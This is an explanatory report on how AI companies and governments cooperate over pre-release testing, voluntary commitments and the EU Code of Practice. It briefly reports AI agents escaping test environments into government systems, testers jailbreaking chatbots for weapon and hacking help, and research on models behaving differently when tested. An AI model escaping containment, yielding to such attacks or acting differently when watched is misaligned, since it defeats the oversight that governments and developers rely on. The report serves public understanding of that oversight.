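# Cooperation between large technology companies and governments over AI safeguards

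## What can a government ask of an AI company before a launch?

A few companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable AI systems. Governments want to know what those systems can do before the public uses them. Since 2023, officials in several countries have asked the companies for written safety policies, access to unreleased models, accident reports and, occasionally, a later launch. The companies have mostly decided for themselves which requests to grant, because few laws require them to grant any.

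A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter that catches questions about nerve agents, a rule that makes the model refuse certain requests, a limit on who may have an account, and a decision to delay the model's release. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. A company can repair or shut off a model that it keeps on its own computers, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and whoever holds it can train the safeguards out of it.

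### The companies

Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were large businesses before chatbots became popular. Alphabet and Meta make most of their money from advertising, Amazon and Microsoft from retail, software and rented computing power, and Nvidia designs the chips that developers use to train most frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI are younger firms that set out to build AI, but they are no longer small. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

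The companies that build frontier models overlap with those that fund and supply them. Alphabet builds models through Google DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic, a direct competitor. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, while both develop their own models. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer and holds stakes in some of its customers. A government that asks OpenAI to postpone a release therefore also affects Microsoft as an investor.

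### From training to release

A developer first trains a model by running text and other data through thousands of chips for weeks or months while the model's parameters adjust, then trains it further to follow some instructions and decline others. At this stage, a government could ask for notice of large training runs, or for evidence that thieves cannot copy the parameters. It would start with little knowledge of the training itself. The New York Times reported that even researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, receive no information about how companies train the leading ones.

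Before launching a model, a company's own staff use it to write code and, increasingly, to help build its successor. The public doesn't see this internal use, which can do harm because a model that writes and runs code may reach systems it should not. Officials who first see the model just before launch miss this stage. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, have broken out of test environments and got into government systems. The committee lists weak controls on training, internal use and containment among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

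Pre-deployment testing is testing by the developer or by outsiders before the public can use the model, and it overlaps with the developer's internal use. The developer measures what the model can do, adds safeguards, tries to break them and fixes the weaknesses it finds. Governments most often get involved at this stage because the model is complete enough to examine and there is still time to change it.

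The company may then release the model to everybody at once, or it may choose a staged release, which starts with a few users and widens access as evidence of safety accumulates. After release, a government can still ask for incident reports or ask the company to withdraw the model, as long as the model runs on the company's machines. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the government's last chance to ask comes before publication. Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by delaying a closed one. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A government that delays a closed model may therefore have only a few months before an open-weight model with similar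 hacking ability is free to download.

### What cooperation costs the company

Publishing a safety policy demands the least of a company. The company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. It sets the thresholds itself, so it can choose ones it expects to meet. Britain has no official standard for judging these policies, and the MPs' list of gaps begins with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds.

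Companies risk more by reporting incidents, because each report gives critics, customers and perhaps courts a record of failure. The incident might be a model that evaded its controls, or a user who carried out an attack with its help. Governments also want to hear of near misses, which offer much the same lessons without the damage. Britain was still considering such reporting in the autumn of 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised only to look at how serious AI incidents and near misses could come to light.

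A company that gives testers access lets outsiders question and attack the model before release. If the safeguards are in place, the testers learn how hard it is to get past them. The New York Times watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of a biological weapon. It refused at first, but complied after they sent it thousands of automated prompts. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Testing takes up engineers' time, risks leaks and can produce unwelcome findings, but it also gives the company expert labour that it would otherwise have to hire. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

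A government can also ask to test a model with its safeguards switched off, to learn what the model could do for somebody who had removed or evaded them. When a model refuses a request, testers cannot tell whether it could have carried it out. Access without safeguards asks more of the company, which has to trust outsiders with a version that will help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Developers still frequently submit versions with reduced safeguards to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre for AI models, according to The Next Web's May 2026 article *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*.

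A company that delays a release loses revenue and some of its lead over rivals that have not agreed to wait. In October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, appealed to developers to accept such delays: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". His appeal left each company to judge what counts as adequate.

A company gives up the most by accepting a veto, because it loses the decision itself and cannot know beforehand how often the government will refuse. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a veto. A government may have other powers, as the United States showed in 2026 when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models.

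The order is rough. A firm with an embarrassing accident to hide might prefer a fortnight's delay to a full report.

### The two testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced at a summit at Bletchley Park. It took its present name in 2025. The institute says it tests leading AI systems before their release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and conducts and funds research into making AI safer. Its subjects include cyberattacks, the influence of chatbots on people's opinions, and whether humans can keep control of a system that does not behave as they intended.

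CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It too started in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and changed its name again in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its mandate under the newest name. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It therefore both examines American companies and advocates for them, a combination absent from UK AISI's account of its own work.

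The British body has a much larger budget, at £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year, and in October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year federal loan of $10 million, which brings CAISI's 2026 total to about $15 million and the ratio to almost six to one.

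Staff numbers are less certain. UK AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer reports that it has over three times as many people as CAISI, which suggests the American centre has a few dozen. The Next Web's figure of "fewer than 200" is consistent with that estimate but less precise. Despite its small staff, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that no company ever released. UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the 2025 to 2026 annual report of DSIT, the science ministry that then housed it. The two counts are not directly comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations.

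By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become an informal part of the centre's chain of command. Some critics feared the centre would soften its findings to suit the industry, while others expected it to gain prominence and perhaps more money.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can make a company do anything. The MPs' committee writes that UK AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The Next Web reports that CAISI cannot issue a subpoena or seek a court order to stop a launch. In June 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center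 measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to Transformer, the bill would give CAISI stability and up to $20 million but leave its work largely unchanged.

UK AISI and CAISI rely on influence, and UK AISI has more of it. Transformer points out that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The prime minister also listens to UK AISI. In November 2026 it warned Andy Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham then spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but he could only ask AI companies to be transparent and offer them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

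### Promises and laws

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law enforces. A binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breaking it. Some instruments mix the two, such as the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting legal duties.

CAISI's agreements with AI companies are voluntary. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agreements date from 2024. The agreements cover evaluation before and after release, as well as related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Any of the five companies can withdraw at any time. The Next Web notes that a developer that discovered a dangerous ability in its own model could legally decline the test and launch anyway. However, the voluntary approach let the government set up a working system in under two years without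 waiting for Congress.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed at the end of November 2026, offers a comparison. It would require providers of essential services such as health, energy and water to report a serious cyberattack within 24 hours, and those that cut corners would face tougher fines, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

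It is unclear whether anything similar will reach AI developers. In October the government tabled an amendment to the bill. Smith (2026), in a hostile commentary titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim, to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Even on Smith's reading, the clause covers developers as suppliers to critical services and does not require every model to pass a test before launch. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected that kind of test on 6 December.

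### Why governments depend on the companies

Reynolds told the BBC that a British AI law would defeat its purpose if Britain passed it and "lost access to the frontier models", on which the country depends. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), officials also fear that a new regulator could end UK AISI's early access to American systems. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, responds that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

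There is a little evidence on the size of the risk. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The four-point gap with the EU gives a very rough idea of how much a law might add, though the two markets differ in other ways. These figures also cover only public releases, so they do not show whether a company would deny access to a government's testers.

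A developer knows what went into a model's training, what its own tests found and what went wrong during internal use. A tester who has only the finished model must infer much of this from its answers, and UK AISI is studying whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it. The institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that it is told nothing about training. Both accounts may be true of different companies or different details, but either way the companies choose what to share.

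Government testers are also short of computing power. Those who can run only short tests may underestimate what a model can do, and UK AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, so it does not need outside help for every test. But its Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI behave as intended, offers researchers up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon, according to the UK government. A new state laboratory for AI and biological threats will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models UK AISI tests.

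Skilled people move between the same few employers. UK AISI pays staff below its senior ranks up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies to work there. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment. Governments could hardly find such expertise elsewhere, but it brings conflicts of interest that have to be resolved. For example, UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute.

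## Have companies kept their voluntary promises to governments?

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises about AI safety to President Biden's administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed up in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House grouped the promises under safety, security and public trust. The companies would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and tell governments, researchers and each other what they learned about managing risks. They would protect the weights (parameters) of unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff, and help outsiders report flaws. To earn the public's trust, they would develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated content, publish their systems' abilities and limits, study the harm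 AI might do to society, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments did not give governments the right to examine models. Companies offered officials information but kept the right to choose who tested their models. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company whose new model only matched GPT-4 had no obligations under it. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best.

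### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

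The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Since both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that signing changed anything.

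The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five earned at most two of the three available points. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right, because the average could not exceed 21% with those scores. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models and mostly passed by default. The eight that did averaged 84%.

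A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a promise, so it does not show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the promise about model weights barely applied to them. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 53% is therefore best read as a lenient measure of the share of promises that companies could be seen to have kept.

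Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models. Britain had announced a similar arrangement in 2023.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, Rishi Sunak announced that like-minded governments and AI companies had agreed to work together to test new models before and after release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies present. Britain's new institute was to do much of the testing.

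It is doubtful that the companies ever agreed in writing to let governments test their models. Only governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. On testing, the British government published a chair's statement, in which the host summarised the discussion and listed the participants. It published no text in which a named company promised to hand over its next model by a certain date. Press reports later described the companies as having signed voluntary commitments. A company could argue that it had agreed to collaborate on testing in general and had never said which models it would share, how early or for how long.

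In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that AI companies were pressing the British government to speed up its tests, partly because delaying a launch is costly. They also wanted to know what the tests involved, how long they would take and how the results would be shared with them. This suggests that some companies had accepted testing in principle, since a firm that meant to refuse would have had little reason to ask about the timetable.

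In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the UK's AI Safety Institute early access, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not done so for their latest models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to having to satisfy separate testers in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

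Clark's explanation has held up fairly well. In June 2024 Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. By the end of the year the British and American institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before their launch. Two of the three companies that Politico had named were doing what Sunak had announced, about a year late, though neither had a new legal duty to do so. The British institute was only five months old when Politico published its report, and had since had time to hire staff and learn how to run the tests.

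### Seoul and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to a formal text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

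Outsiders could check whether companies kept their promise to publish their policies, because it had a deadline. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the weeks before the Paris summit, while xAI published only a draft. The promise to stop is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

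The Seoul text was weaker on outside testing than Sunak's announcement. Companies would take account of external evaluations "as appropriate", for instance by independent evaluators, by their "home governments" (those of the countries where they have their headquarters) or by other bodies those governments deemed appropriate. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the home government was that of the United States, and the text gave Britain no right of its own to test their models.

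In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on its safety tests. About three weeks later it published a model card, a short document describing the model and its evaluation, but critics said it lacked detail. In August, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. The signatories wanted to know which outside bodies had tested the model and when.

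Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks by UK AISI and other outside testers. In the spring it had argued that the March version was experimental and that it would publish full documentation at general release. That argument is weak on safety grounds, since the public could already use the model, but it is harder to dismiss under the wording of the commitments. Signatories had promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments and to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks, "if at all". They had not promised to publish on the day of launch, and they could withhold commercially sensitive details. The parliamentarians therefore had a good case that Google had ignored the purpose of the promise, but a weaker case that it had broken the wording.

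### Washington asks Britain to wait

By 2026, early access for UK AISI had become routine enough that an exception made news. In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to the institute. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Politico's 2024 report contradicts that, unless the claim covers only releases from Claude 3.5 Sonnet onward. Anthropic offered the model only to some American organisations and wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and others.

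Three weeks later a likely reason emerged. Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model.

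Anthropic appears to have complied. It withheld Mythos 5.1 and declined to comment, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that his staff had not had access to the model. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second model in a month that the company declined to submit, though Anthropic did not confirm it.

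OpenAI's response is less clear. UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in early September, the same week Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, even though OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as "critical". Either the American government had finished with Astra first, or the policy was looser than the official claimed. OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on the same day as Opus 5.5. Politico's sources expected UK AISI not to get access to them, but OpenAI declined to comment and nobody has publicly established whether it did.

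Formally, the White House asked only for first access to new models. But developers often launch a model soon after testing ends, so if American officials take most of the time available, British testers will get it when the public does or later. By then, people will already be using a model with any weaknesses the testers find.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give Britain early access without displeasing Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither company nor the president's representatives had confirmed this, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the request. The reversal also did not oblige anyone to share a model. Constantin notes that by early December UK AISI had reported that two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking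 test in five hours. OpenAI's models were evidently reaching the institute again, though that result does not show that they arrived before launch.

### Why promises failed

Vague wording accounts for many of the disputes, including the one over Gemini. The researchers who scored the White House promises disagreed at first on almost a quarter of their judgements, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main cause. One promise was to "empower" trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product, and only Google and Inflection showed enough evidence to earn that point. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The Seoul deadline for safety policies came close to this, so it is easy to tell which companies met it.

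But vague wording cannot explain why companies that signed nearly the same text scored anywhere from 13% to 83%. No company earned all three points for protecting weights, but each point went to at least one company, so it was possible to publish something on each without showing thieves how to steal the weights. Some of the other companies probably did not think publishing was worth the effort.

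A company can fairly be called unwilling when it understands a request, could meet it and has nobody stopping it. Meta in 2024 fits this description best, because Clegg openly preferred to deal with one government. OpenAI and Anthropic fit it less well, since they began to share models once the practical problems eased. Outsiders could not tell the two cases apart in April 2024, and the difference became clear only over the rest of the year.

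Mythos 5.1 is the best example of pressure from another government. Anthropic had given UK AISI earlier models, so it knew how to share them and had seemed willing to. The White House made a request, not an order, so Anthropic could in principle have refused. But it had strong reasons not to, because the same administration had imposed export controls on its models earlier in the year. Anthropic might also have limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations anyway. The timing and the official's account make American pressure the most probable explanation, but the company has never said so.

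Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Governments can fix vague wording by drafting better promises, and they can pass laws to bind companies that are unwilling to keep their promises. A British law would do much less to counter pressure from Washington, because an American company would then have to disobey one of the two governments, and it has far more to lose by disobeying its own.

### Britain's decision not to require testing

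On 23 September 2026, the day before Politico published its report, the AI minister wrote to Liam Byrne's committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). By December ministers had ruled out a legal duty to carry out independent testing before release, at least for the time being. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, spoke against such a duty on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December.

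His main reason was fear of losing access to American models. He also argued that no country could pass such a law alone. Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. He pointed to the rivalry between the United States and China, which drives much of the AI race, and said that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) adds another reason, that Britain already oversees AI through its sector regulators.

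These arguments are not equally good. The rivalry between the United States and China shows that Britain cannot slow AI development worldwide, but a duty to test models sold in Britain would not need to slow it. Sector regulators oversee AI in use, for example in a hospital or a bank. A medical regulator is poorly placed to find out whether a general-purpose model can break into computer networks, and the developer has usually released the model by the time it reaches a hospital.

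The argument about access is harder to answer, and the events of September support both sides. Britain relied on goodwill rather than a testing law, and still lost early access to Mythos 5.1. But a law covering products sold in Britain would not have secured access either, because Anthropic was not offering that model to British customers. For a model meant for general sale, such as Opus 5.5, the law would have forced Anthropic either to defy the White House by submitting the model to UK AISI or to keep it off the British market. Reynolds expects companies in that position to stay away, while Byrne expects them to find the British market worth some inconvenience. Nobody has tested either prediction.

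Some of the pressure for a stricter policy comes from inside the state. The day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, used a speech at the Doha Forum to ask developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before commercial release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she compared this testing with the safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted it to cover open-weight models too. She called for testing to become an established requirement of AI development, which falls short of a call for legislation, although the aviation and medicine checks she cited are compulsory.

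The British government hopes to get the same result by international agreement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and Andy Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. If the United States joined, the compact would deal with the problem that a British law cannot, because the US government would itself have agreed to the testing. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections in Britain before the talks end.

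## Why did Meta refuse Europe's code of practice when its rivals signed?

The European Union went further than Britain and passed a law. Its AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules for any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act states these rules only in broad terms, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked independent experts to write a voluntary Code of Practice explaining how to follow them. In the summer of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

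### What the Act requires

Since August 2025, every provider of a new general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to EOC's notice *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

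Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the potential to do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would take ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month at about 40% of their top speed. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed this threshold or will pass it. The company can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is equally capable.

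The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

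Meta used to publish the weights of its best models, and the Act excuses providers of free, open models from some of the documentation. But the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*), so Meta would gain little from it at the frontier, where it now claims to be. When Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, it said the model matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work but did not announce whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

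### What a company gains by signing

The Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code, but signers have an easier way to prove that they comply. The European Commission and a board of member states have accepted the Code as adequate for this purpose. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signers will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. The Commission also promised to focus its enforcement on whether signers were keeping to the Code. Until August 2026, it would treat signers that fell short as acting in good faith and help them to comply.

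Companies that don't sign the Code have to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code measure by measure. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, writes that signers could expect smaller fines. The Act lets the Commission consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. The maximum fine for any company, whether or not it signs, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which took in about $164 billion in 2024, 3% would have been almost $5 billion.

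### Who wrote the Code

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the work on assessing risks. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, handled transparency and copyright. More than 1,400 stakeholders took part, according to NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*. They included AI developers, other businesses, academics, authors' groups and campaigners.

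The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) notes that the final text was due on 2 May but came out on 10 July. That was three weeks before the duties began to apply. The drafts became shorter and easier to follow. The number of safety and security commitments fell from 16 in the March version to ten in the final one, partly because some were merged.

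The list of systemic risks that companies had to assess changed in substance. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. The March draft moved it, with other threats to fundamental rights, to an optional list, and several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act protested. In the final text, every signer must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which of them matter for their model.

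Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that the big developers had privileged access. The Commission had invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs. Most other participants sent written comments or typed questions into an app during large online meetings, where participants' votes helped decide which questions the chairs answered. The Commission had announced the workshops openly, and there was a practical reason for them, since only the developers knew whether a measure would work inside their companies. But these companies also had the most to gain from weaker measures, and campaigners had no equivalent meetings where they could respond.

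The effect of this access is harder to show. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, presented the participants' influence as a strength, saying the Code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The drafts show concessions, such as the change to the list of risks, but the chairs also received written comments from hundreds of other participants, which may have prompted those changes. Meta had the same access as its rivals but rejected the Code.

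### What signers must do before a launch

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signer first writes a framework that sets out how it will assess risks, which levels of danger it will define and who in the company is responsible. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, then send the AI Office a copy within five working days. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies had also agreed to write a safety policy, but no authority was entitled to read the unpublished parts.

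The company then works out how the model could cause each kind of harm and tests whether it has the abilities to do so. The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent assessors must also test the model. A company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified assessors early enough and found none.

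Next, the company adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. These safeguards can include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or releasing it in stages. The company must also protect the weights from outside criminals and its own staff. Signatories to the White House commitments had a worse record on this than on any of their other promises. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must not launch the model.

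A company should give the AI Office a report by launch day that explains the model's tests, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim version on time. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a company can launch the model the day it submits the report. The Code therefore gives officials far more information than any earlier promise did, but the company still decides when its model is ready.

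### Three answers in July 2025

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July. He said Meta would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He also wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Two weeks later, Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company had signed.

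On 31 July xAI said it would sign the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It called the copyright provisions overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. The choice was unusual because the safety chapter is the most demanding for a frontier developer. xAI must still meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, and find its own way to prove that it does.

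Google signed the whole Code despite criticising it. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. These complaints overlap with Meta's and xAI's. Google seems to have decided that it could accept the Code and object to it as a signatory, so disagreement with the text cannot by itself explain why Meta did not sign.

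Meta may have had other reasons to refuse. In July 2025 its main models were open-weight, which would have made it hard to monitor their use as a safeguard, but the French developer Mistral also publishes weights and it signed. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell AI to European businesses, which may want proof that a supplier follows the law, whereas Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Meta was also fighting the Commission over its other products, and the Commission had fined it €200 million under EU competition rules that April. The difference in customers is probably the best explanation, though Meta has never given it.

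### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

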